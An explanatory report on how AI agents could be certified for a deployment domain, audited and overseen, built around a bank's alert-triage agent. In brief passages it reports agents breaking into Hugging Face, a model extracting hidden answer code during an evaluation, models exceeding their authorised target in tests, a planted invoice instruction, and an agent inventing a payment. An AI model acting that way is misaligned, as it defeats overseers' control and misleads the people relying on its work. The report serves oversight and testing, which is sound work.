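# Certifying AI agents for a deployment domain and auditing their behaviour and incidents

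## What does it mean to certify, audit and oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. It can query a database, edit a file, send a message or release a payment, then choose its next step based on the result, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more models and act within an environment.

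A body that certifies an AI agent states that the agent met set requirements for a particular kind of work under particular conditions. The agent's deployment domain is the set of tasks, data, users, places and conditions for which somebody has approved it. This is similar to a self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, such as only on motorways in dry weather. Much of this approval process for agents is still a proposal, though a private scheme already certifies agents and at least one government agency has published audit guidelines. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, describes in detail what a domain-specific claim would contain.

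The question is pressing in late 2026 because agents now do long stretches of work that nobody watches. In November, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, relayed OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's coding agents finish, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Each day they run 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher, or about 45 hours of activity, which no researcher could follow live. Agents have also accessed systems without authorisation. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) concludes from this incident that traditional security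 controls are not enough.

OpenAI's figures also give a reason to approve agents for one kind of work at a time. The agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not be the only cause of the rise since March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark charts suggest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A headline score alone therefore gives an organisation rather little information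 about how an agent will do on the organisation's own work.

### Why the thing to certify is a deployment

A model alone cannot do anything to a bank account. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions, instructions and limits. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, count prompts, memory, retry logic, credential handling and the checking of results among the harness's parts. They write the whole as

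S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A change to any of the four makes a different system, even when M stays the same.

The harness can have a large effect on test scores. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with what the testers call a "Provider Adapter" harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral standard harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

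Risk depends on configuration at least as much. A bank might install one model twice. The first installation can only read customer records, so a mistake produces a wrong answer or, at worst, a leak. The second holds payment credentials, so the same mistake can send money out of the bank. Hsu and colleagues make this point about any product that moves from a test environment with read-only credentials to one with production credentials, so they attach their proposed claim to a deployment, meaning one agent as one organisation has configured it. They identify a deployment by its model and version, harness and policy settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and when that configuration was in force. A vendor's tests of the product can go into the file as evidence, but they cannot replace a claim about what the bank set up.

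Feng and colleagues usefully distinguish agency from autonomy. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so an agent with few tools has little of it. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to run without its user's involvement. An agent that runs unwatched in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. A certifier who only sets how often an agent must ask permission therefore hasn't limited what it can do between requests.

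### Five activities that people confuse

An evaluator measures a system by setting it tasks, running it and reporting how it behaved. In September 2026, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which it had tested on five tasks over ten business days of access. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Even when an evaluation only measures behaviour, its result can depend on the evaluator's choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

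Developers also evaluate their own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. These results describe how two models behaved in one test, but they don't concern a named deployment, and no outside party has vouched for them.

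A certifier's job is to vouch for something, and other industries have settled terms for this, which the two main international standards bodies publish in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international association of accreditation bodies, quotes the standard's definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". To attest is to decide that the evidence demonstrates conformity with the requirements and to issue a statement saying so. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the thing as a user. When a company makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. A certificate for an agent is therefore a statement by a named body that a named deployment or product met stated requirements, for a stated time.

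Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed, for instance if the agent gained a tool that could manipulate a database. They name METR as a possible issuer, but METR's disclaimer about Claude Opus 5.5 shows that much would have to change first. An evaluator can certify an agent only if it has a requirement to test against and is willing to take responsibility for the decision.

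An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, which the auditor reports to someone who relies on it. ISO/IEC insist that the requirements be set before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to look for. With an agent, the evidence would include the configuration, the permissions and the action log, which records in time order what the agent received, which tools it called and what they returned. The reader of the findings might be a certifier, a board or a regulator. The auditor doesn't have to be an outsider. If a company brings in a consultant to perform an internal audit on its behalf and under its control, the standard still classes the work as first-party. A company that says "external experts" audited its agent may mean this kind of audit.

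Incident investigation starts with an event and works back to its causes. The event may be an incident, in which an agent's behaviour caused or contributed to harm, or a near miss, in which it could have done so but did not. An auditor who finds every required control in place can report no problems, but an investigator must still explain why harm occurred, and may conclude that the requirements left something out.

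Oversight means having both the authority and the means to change what an agent does or to stop it. A manager who may suspend an agent but cannot revoke its credentials lacks the means. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove effective control, since somebody must also notice in time that it needs pressing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance on agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the agency wants each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions its task needs, tamper-proof logs and a way for people to halt it immediately. An organisation with these means still has to decide who may use them, and whether that person approves consequential actions in advance or only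 watches the logs and stops the agent if needed.

### Certificates, accreditation and licences

A certificate is worth little if anybody can issue one, so older industries use accreditation, in which a separate body checks the competence and independence of a certifier or auditor and formally recognises it. ISO uses "certification" for a product, service or system and "accreditation" for the body that certifies it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked in November 2026 about the White House's recent accord with AI companies, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though she heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and has a commercial interest in the answer.

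There is already a small example of accreditation for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a standard for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. In November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that AIUC had fully accredited it to assess agents against that standard, after watching it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. No government took part, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary does not require one, since an accreditation body may derive its authority from the state, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the scheme. However, this arrangement means that AIUC both owns the standard and judges the firms that apply it.

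A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and a certificate does not give that permission. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces an ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not of itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. In some industries the law requires firms to hold a certificate, but that obligation comes from the law rather than from the certificate.

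The legal position for agents is often unclear. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, published guidelines on 4 November 2026 that prescribe a yearly independent audit for AI systems of moderate risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*. Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) notes that the guidelines give no commencement date and do not make clear whether every provision is enforceable. In the United States, the federal banking agencies excluded agents from their model-risk guidance in April 2026 and referred banks to their broader risk-management practices. Hsu and colleagues describe the result as a vacuum in what supervisors expect.

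### One agent through the cycle

A bank's monitoring software flags transactions that might be money laundering, and analysts then decide which alerts need action. One worked example in Hsu and colleagues is an agent for this job. It reads the alert, retrieves the customer's transaction history, drafts an account of events and recommends what to do. An analyst must approve before the bank resolves the case. The agent is not allowed to close a case, freeze an account or file a report with the authorities.

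Suppose a bank builds this agent, and an independent assessor tests it and issues a certificate. The certificate names the deployment, covers two patterns of suspicious activity among retail customers, and lapses after one month, or sooner if there is a material change. It also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet whatever its average score, such as not putting a fabricated fact into a drafted account.

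In the third week an auditor compares the bank's records with the certificate. The permissions match, but the approval log shows that analysts accept nearly every recommendation within seconds and hardly ever edit one. Although a person formally approves each recommendation, the agent is in practice close to deciding alone. The auditor reports this, and the bank schedules a review.

Before the review takes place, the agent recommends dismissing an alert and cites a salary payment that does not appear in the customer's records. The analyst approves, and the proceeds of a fraud leave the bank the next morning. The agent's accountable owner exercises oversight by suspending it. Investigators then reconstruct the case from the action log and find three causes. A search tool that had worked correctly in every test returned an incomplete transaction history without an error message. The model filled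 the gap with a plausible payment. The analysts' daily targets left no time to open the underlying records, and the auditor had already seen a symptom of this problem.

The bank revises the agent's limits. The agent may no longer recommend dismissal when a history is incomplete, every fact in a draft must link to a record, and each analyst receives fewer cases a day. These changes make a new deployment, which the old certificate doesn't cover. The assessor therefore tests again, this time including truncated histories. Hsu and colleagues describe the same process in general terms. In their account, evidence from daily operation either supports the claim about a deployment or voids it. If the claim is voided, the institution's management must decide again about the deployment, and may leave the agent switched off.

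## How can a deployment domain be defined precisely enough to certify for?

Self-driving car engineers already have a vocabulary for describing where a machine may act alone, and people who write proposals for AI agents have borrowed much of it. *J3016* (2021), a reference document from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, describes an operational design domain as a set of conditions, which may concern the weather, place, time of day, traffic or road. One example is a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a lorry that collects parts at a seaport by day and drives them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

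The domain is separate from the level of automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) and depends on what the person and the system each do. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. A Level 3 system alerts a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, such as by parking on the shoulder.

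A driving automation level means little unless the domain is also specified. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A car that drives itself at Level 3 on open roads in bad weather is a harder engineering problem, despite its lower level. SAE International therefore describes a feature by both its level and its domain, and calls the pair a "usage specification".

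The domain also determines what testers need to test. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards association, points out that the situations a vehicle may meet depend on its domain. A shuttle on a city route has to cope with pedestrians and cyclists, which a system restricted to dry, divided motorways should rarely encounter.

However, J3016 supplies terms but no requirements, so nobody can certify a car against it. A certifier also needs a document that sets requirements for one domain. A recent example for motorways is ISO 23792-1:2026. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, this standard defines the states an automated system can be in and the conditions for moving between them, and sets out test procedures for driving within a single lane.

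### Why conditions of use do not bound an agent

A car can steer, brake and accelerate. These few movements can do great damage, but engineers know what they are before the car leaves the factory, so it makes sense to concentrate on where and when the car may use them. An AI agent in a bank can summarise a case, close it, freeze the account or report the customer to the authorities, all within the same permitted setting and with the same customers and records. These actions have very different consequences even though the conditions of use are identical.

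Hsu and colleagues conclude that agents need more than one axis and propose four. In their Agent Reliability Profile, an institution claims that one deployment functions reliably within a stated scope, which they write as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment. T is its autonomy tier, O its operational design domain, A⁺ the set of action classes that the agent may take, A⁻ the set that it may not take, and C the control envelope around it. The two action sets belong to one axis. The Profile that the institution issues adds four things to this scope:

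P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with a record of where each item came from. F lists the floors and whether the agent met them. V states how long the claim holds and what would void it, and I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method. There is no overall score.

### Who takes over at each autonomy tier

Hsu and colleagues adapt their tiers from driving and similar engineering scales. They define each tier by what the agent does and who or what provides the fallback.

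| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person performs the task | None needed, as the person is the operator | Drafts a summary of an earnings call, which an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, throughout | Drafts one email to a client about a fee change |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person's approval for every material action | The person, throughout | Fills in a loan application but pauses before each write to the bank's systems |
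| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trade-surveillance alerts and escalates unknown patterns |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

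If nobody has specified a deployment's limits or fallback, the deployment gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The institution must then fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

Hsu and colleagues assign tiers based on evidence, whereas SAE International assigns driving levels based on what the manufacturer intended, and holds that no complete set of tests could verify a level. If the person who should be ready to take over a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3. A deployment, by contrast, reaches T2 only if its approval log shows that reviewers take time over proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, whatever its settings.

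This rule lets an examiner disprove the tier, though T3 may be too generous a rating for such a deployment. An agent at T3 asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a hazard. If its designers relied on an analyst to check every case, they may never have built the triggers for those requests. The agent then has neither an attentive approver nor a working handover, which is closer to U.

Hsu and colleagues note that a T4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable. They therefore record six other sources of risk alongside the tier: how sensitive the data are, whether the agent's actions can be undone, how it affects customers and markets, whether its tools are fixed in advance, who is responsible for the whole system, and how many parties it affects.

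### What belongs in the domain

For a bank's agent, the domain covers the use case, the data, the scope of operation, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, from dispute resolution to tax-loss harvesting, but a use case alone does not define a domain. Sorting alerts about retail customers in one country would be a different domain from sorting alerts about companies in another, because the data, the law and the damage from a mistake all differ.

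They think that a standard can specify only the format of this axis, and that institutions must write the domains themselves, one at a time. That is realistic, but two banks could fill in the same form and still test their agents on cases of quite different difficulty. The last phase of their programme is a shared test environment for a single banking domain, which would come closest to what the motorway standard provides.

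### Grading actions by how hard they are to undo

The action axis has twelve classes.

| Class | Action | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve records | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft something for a person | Fully |
| A4 | Recommend a decision or route a case | Fully |
| A5 | Write internally, such as a case note | Yes |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly |
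| A7 | Communicate outside the institution | With difficulty |
| A8 | Transact within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | No |
| A10 | File with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change access rights or infrastructure | No, and it raises other risks |
| A12 | Delegate to other agents or create them | It amplifies what the agent can do |

The order is rough, since blocking a card (A8) is easier to reverse than writing to a customer (A7). It is practical because banks already manage permissions for these kinds of action. An examiner can compare the permitted actions with the agent's actual access rights and with the tool calls it has made.

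The grades describe the action, not its consequences. A recommendation counts as fully reversible because nobody has to follow it. But in the earlier example of the bank's anti-money-laundering agent, an analyst followed a bad recommendation, and the proceeds of a fraud left the bank. A low action class therefore offers protection only if whoever acts on the agent's work checks it first, so the action axis depends on the autonomy tier.

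Reading is a similar case. On this axis alone, an agent that reads records by itself ranks below an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Yet an agent with access to every customer's file could do serious harm through a leak. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data next to the tier but leave leaks and theft through security flaws outside the Profile.

### The control envelope, and four ways for the claim to fail

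The control envelope has layers because controls in different places catch different mistakes. At the model layer, the agent writes out its plan before acting and flags steps it cannot undo. The tool layer limits the agent's credentials and caps transaction values. The harness contains the approval gates and logs every tool call. The environment separates the agent from other systems and lets the institution roll back changes. A multi-agent system needs a further layer to check messages between agents and stop one failure from spreading. Agents built on a shared platform also need a layer that controls who may register or change an agent or a tool.

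Suppose an invoice that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The model may not recognise the trick, but the agent cannot make the payment if the tool layer gives it no payment credentials.

Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls across these six layers, but they don't say which ones a deployment must have. The Profile records the envelope an institution chose, and tests show whether that envelope exists in practice. An institution could therefore issue an accurate Profile of a badly protected agent. A certifier would have to set minimum controls for each domain, or rely on a regulator to set them.

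Each part of the claim can fail in its own way:

- The tier claim fails if the approval log shows reflexive acceptance.
- The domain claim fails if the agent carries on after leaving its domain.
- The action claim fails if the agent's access rights allow a class outside A⁺, even if the agent has never used them.
- The envelope claim fails if a control appears in the documents but is missing from the running system.

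These failures require different evidence. An examiner can find excess permissions and missing controls largely by reading the configuration. Judging the tier requires records of how people behaved in that deployment, which laboratory tests cannot supply. Judging the domain requires running the agent on cases outside it.

### The alert-triage claim in full

Hsu and colleagues place the money-laundering agent from the earlier example at T2 because of the analyst's approval.

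Its domain is retail transaction-monitoring alerts for only two patterns. One is structuring, which means splitting a large sum into smaller transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. The other is the rapid movement of funds through an account. The domain also includes the material the agent works with: the case-management system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data, guides to the two patterns and the bank's standard for filing reports.

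The permitted set is A1 to A4, from reading case data to recommending an outcome. The prohibited set covers closing cases, freezing accounts, filing reports, notifying a customer, contacting a third party and sharing customer data outside the case. The control envelope consists of the analyst's approval, read-only access to customer data and a record that preserves the evidence behind each recommendation.

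The agent must meet four floors. It must not attempt a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact, and it must not put a fabricated fact into a draft. It must also detect the edge of its domain at a rate above a mandatory threshold, and handle customer data in a way that testers have verified. If the agent attempts a prohibited filing and software blocks it, the control has worked, but the agent still fails the first floor.

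The claim excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies. It also excludes other jurisdictions and any configuration with looser controls. The claim lasts one month, but ends earlier if there is a material change to the model, the tools, the patterns covered or the controls.

This is far more precise than "approved for compliance work", but a certifier would still have to settle several points. The example gives no figure for the mandatory threshold. Internal notes (A5), moving funds (A9), changing access rights (A11) and creating other agents (A12) are neither in the permitted set nor on the prohibited list. The test for the action axis closes this gap, because any access right outside A⁺ makes the claim fail. A certificate should state that rule so that nobody reads an unlisted action as allowed. People can still disagree about which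 class an action belongs to. For example, an agent that saves its draft in the case file has arguably made an internal note.

The tier is debatable too. This agent reads, analyses, drafts and recommends but cannot change anything in the bank's systems, so one could place it at T0, where an agent only reads or suggests and a person performs the task. The choice matters because an examiner must check how carefully analysts approve recommendations under T2 but not under T0. T2 seems the better answer because analysts can easily come to rely on a finished recommendation, but the definitions allow either. Hsu and colleagues plan to give different institutions the same example deployments and see whether they classify them alike. Until someone does this, nobody will know whether two certifiers would describe the same agent in the same way.

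### Autonomy certificates and the role of the user

Feng and colleagues start from the user's role. They imagine an agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, and vary how it works with its user. The request is always to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or completes code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan and divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who can comment, request changes or pause the agent but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log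 and use an emergency off-switch.

To obtain an autonomy certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which engineers write to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. An outside body would then run its own private evaluations, perhaps with a person or another AI available to help if the agent asks. If the results supported the case, the outside body would issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level of autonomy, given its specifications (its model, prompts and tools) and its operational environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

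The numbers in the two schemes do not match. The alert-triage agent investigates by itself and then asks an analyst to approve, which puts it close to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. Hsu and colleagues call it T2, the middle of their five tiers. A buyer therefore learns little from an advertisement for a "level 4 agent" without knowing which scale the vendor means.

Feng and colleagues describe the working relationship between analyst and agent in more detail. T2 could cover both an analyst who plans each investigation with the agent and one who sees only the finished recommendation, as long as each approves every material action. A bank that wants its analysts to keep their investigative skills would care about the difference, and Feng and colleagues recommend the collaborative levels partly for this reason. Their certificate also applies to the developer's agent, so it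 could inform every customer who buys the agent, whereas a Profile covers one institution's deployment.

Feng and colleagues' certificate leaves out most of what determines how much damage an agent can do. Its specifications include the agent's tools, but it doesn't list forbidden actions, set a minimum quality of work or describe the controls around the agent. An agent's level may also reveal little about its risk. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one agent can earn money entirely by itself, while another fails alone but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval. The first is at level 5 and the second at level 4, but their risks are similar.

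The schemes also treat an inattentive approver differently. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the agent's design, so an agent that still asks for approval remains at level 4 even when its user has stopped reading the requests. They recognise the danger of rubber-stamping but list it as an open design question. Under the Profile, the agent's tier would change if its user stopped reading the requests.

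A bank could use both by including a vendor's autonomy certificate in the evidence for its own Profile. But both are still proposals. Feng and colleagues outline a procedure, and Hsu and colleagues say their next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments.

### General-purpose agents

A domain is hard to define for an agent that does whatever an employee asks. SAE International handles the comparable case in driving with Level 5, which has no limits of place or weather beyond those of a typically skilled human driver in the same region. There is no equally familiar standard of human skill for office work, which includes tasks that only a few specialists can do.

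One solution is to certify each of an agent's uses separately. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the version of the driving standard that SAE International publishes jointly with ISO, allows one system to have several features, each with its own level of automation and domain. A bank could likewise certify a general assistant for alert triage and answering policy questions, and leave its other uses uncertified. This would work only if software changed the agent's permissions whenever it switched tasks, because otherwise the agent would have its widest permissions during every task.

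Some companies have built platforms on which staff create their own agents. One, at the payments company Stripe, connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues think that one Profile for such a platform would be too broad to constrain any agent. They propose that the platform carry a separate claim about its ceilings: the highest tier that any agent on it can have, the actions that software blocks and the data that no session can reach. A certifier can therefore make a broad statement about what a general-purpose agent is unable to do, but has to examine each kind of work separately to say how well the agent does it.

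### Tools chosen at run time

The action claim assumes that somebody can compare the agent's tools with its permitted set. Hsu and colleagues observe that published designs for safe deployment make the same assumption. These designs assume that the institution lists the tools beforehand, that every tool call passes through a control system, and that the agent cannot gain new tools while it runs. The exception is agents on a platform, which may pick tools while running, but only from a controlled registry.

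Institutions with a mixture of old and new systems may be unable to produce a complete list of the tools an agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues would scrutinise such deployments closely whatever tier they claim, and have asked readers whether the framework should accommodate these cases or record them as a gap. Recording a gap seems right for a certificate, because nobody can show that an agent is unable to move money without knowing which tools it can reach.

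Even a complete list may not be enough, since one tool can belong to several classes. An agent with a web browser can read a page (A1), send a message (A7) or pay a bill (A9). The certifier therefore has to classify what the agent can do with each tool, and the institution may have to restrict which sites the agent can reach and which accounts it can log in to.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting permissions vary with the circumstances. It defines an "autonomy envelope".

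𝓔(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

where ŵ is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, L the autonomy level, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H the longest stretch that the agent may run before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the system may only tighten the envelope. A certifier would then have to approve the rule that turns conditions into permissions, which is harder to test than a fixed list but better suited to an agent whose circumstances change during a task.

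### Several agents acting together

Three agents might share the job of making a payment. One retrieves the account details, another constructs the transaction and a third submits it. An examiner who read each agent's Profile separately might find that none had permission to move money, although the three can move it together.

Hsu and colleagues therefore want one Profile for the whole system. It would list any action class that emerges from combining the agents, and where in the chain a control can stop it. It would also record how the agents communicate, who may delegate what and how credentials pass between them. The domain becomes the union of the agents' separate domains plus the channel that connects them. Testers have to test the system as a whole, so certifying each agent separately is not enough to certify the system.

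Feng and colleagues also suggest that certificates could help developers choose agents that work well together. Agents that were all at level 1 would wait for somebody to give them tasks, while agents that were all at level 5 might hardly communicate and would be difficult for people to steer or audit. However, their definition of a user includes other AI agents, so the approver for a level 4 agent may be another agent. A chain of such agents could complete a payment without any person approving it. For consequential actions, a certificate would need to specify whether the approver is human.

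Bensalem and colleagues leave the extension of their own design to several agents as an open problem.

### An agent that must notice it has left its domain

All of these limits depend on something detecting when the agent crosses them. In driving, SAE International expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to do this themselves, by monitoring their domain and preventing operation outside it. The boundary need not be sharp. In one of SAE's examples, a feature requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the car can rely on its map and the vehicle in front, but if they stay faded for longer, it asks the driver to take over.

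Hsu and colleagues similarly require an agent to halt, refuse or escalate, as its Profile specifies, when a request, an observation or a resource lies outside the tested domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to act on a margin call. That case is fairly easy to recognise because the request is explicitly for a different kind of work.

The alert-triage agent has more difficulty telling whether it is inside its domain than a driving system, which can measure speed and light directly. Its domain includes structuring and excludes trade-based laundering, but the purpose of the investigation may be to find out which of the two has happened. The agent can start inside its domain and discover several documents later that the case centres on false invoices. It then has to stop, even though it could easily continue and produce a convincing draft. To recognise that it should stop,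 it has to judge what kind of crime it is looking at, using the same model that may be mistaken about the case.

Bensalem and colleagues define the domain as a certified subset of the states of the world that the agent might meet. They propose a separate layer that estimates the current state before the agent acts and checks whether it is in the domain, yes or no. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. A dim corridor is still within the domain, but the robot must move more slowly there. They argue that checking the plan alone could not do this, because the model writes the plan before anyone has observed the rooms.

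The argument for a separate check is convincing, but the check depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. Bensalem and colleagues concede that they have not solved how to keep the guarantee when conditions drift from those at certification. The problem may be worse for a bank's agent than for a care-home robot. The robot has sensors, but the agent often has only the records its tools return, and a truncated transaction history can look the same as a complete but short one.

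A certifier can reduce the problem by preferring conditions that something other than the agent's model can check, such as "the search returned every transaction in the period" rather than "the agent understands the customer's transactions". If the database reports how many transactions there should be, software can compare that number with the number returned and hand the case to an analyst if they differ.

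## What evidence would show that an agent stays within its limits?

The configuration of a bank's alert-triage agent shows which actions its permissions allow, but testers have to run the agent to find out whether it will invent a payment, or whether it will notice that a case about split deposits has become one about false invoices. They then have to work out how much a limited number of runs can establish.

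### A test plan for one agent

Hsu and colleagues build the test plan from the four parts of the operating boundary. The autonomy tier determines which approvals, handovers and safe states to test, and the domain determines which data, tools and people the test must reproduce. Testers match every permitted and prohibited action to specific tool operations. Before they start, they decide how many runs to make, how to vary the conditions and which results are good enough. They also record which likely failures each test could miss.

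Testers of the alert-triage agent would start with ordinary cases, such as a customer who makes four cash deposits just below the reporting threshold, then add difficult cases from inside the domain, such as a market trader whose honest takings follow the same pattern. To decide whether the agent passes, they would check whether its recommendation is correct, which records it opened, whether the facts in its draft come from those records, and whether it tried anything outside its permissions.

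Cases at the edge of the domain work best in pairs. Suppose a shopkeeper splits deposits and also pays invoices from a foreign supplier. The agent should finish the case in the version where the invoices are genuine and hand it over in the version where they are false. Without such pairs, an agent could get a perfect score for detecting the boundary by handing over anything unusual, which would leave the analysts with most of the work.

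Testers then try hostile inputs, such as a payment reference containing the words "compliance has cleared this customer" or a supposed manager telling the agent to close the case itself. They record the attempts that software blocks as well as the actions that get through, since an agent that attempts a prohibited action fails its floor either way.

The testers then make the tools fail, for example by having a search time out, return garbled data, or return only the first 50 transactions without warning that there are more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing with harmless changes, such as a new date format or a reworded request. An agent that fails because a database returned its columns in a different order is too brittle for daily work.

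Agents that rely on a person to take over need separate tests for late handovers, such as when the agent asks for help and nobody answers for an hour. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asked at the right moment, how long the person took to acknowledge the request, and how long it was before that person was competently in control. They would also check what information reached the person, whether the unfinished work survived, and what the agent did while it waited.

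Finally, testers repeat the same cases, because a model can respond differently to identical input. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with "outcome consistency". If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task on which it always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0.

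Two agents can have the same success rate but very different consistency. An agent that always succeeds at 80 out of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20 has a consistency of 1, and a bank could avoid its failures by not assigning it those 20 tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every task has a consistency of 0.36, and no subset of the tasks is safe to give it. Consistency should be reported with accuracy, because an agent that fails at everything also scores 1.

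Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve such metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy did. This is a good reason to repeat the tests when a vendor offers a more capable model. Their study left out deliberate attacks, so a certifier would have to test for those separately.

### Why an average can hide a disqualifying failure

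Suppose two agents each draft 1,000 case summaries. The first writes 990 good summaries and invents a fact in each of the other ten. The second writes 930 good summaries and leaves 70 visibly incomplete, so an analyst has to finish them. The first agent has the higher average score, 99% to 93%. But its invented facts could let a fraud through, and a minimum standard on fabricated facts would disqualify it.

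Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. They average consistency, robustness and predictability, and report safety separately as

R_safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation)

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. They treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, which other strengths cannot offset.

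However, this safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in four out of 100. A certifier who cares about one kind of failure has to count it separately.

Hsu and colleagues want institutions to set minimum standards before the test runs begin. Otherwise, a team facing a launch deadline might find three fabricated facts in 1,000 drafts and then set the limit at 0.5% so that the agent passes.

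### Assisted evaluation

Most benchmarks measure whether an agent can finish a task alone. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which finds the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. A standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps when asked and records the help given.

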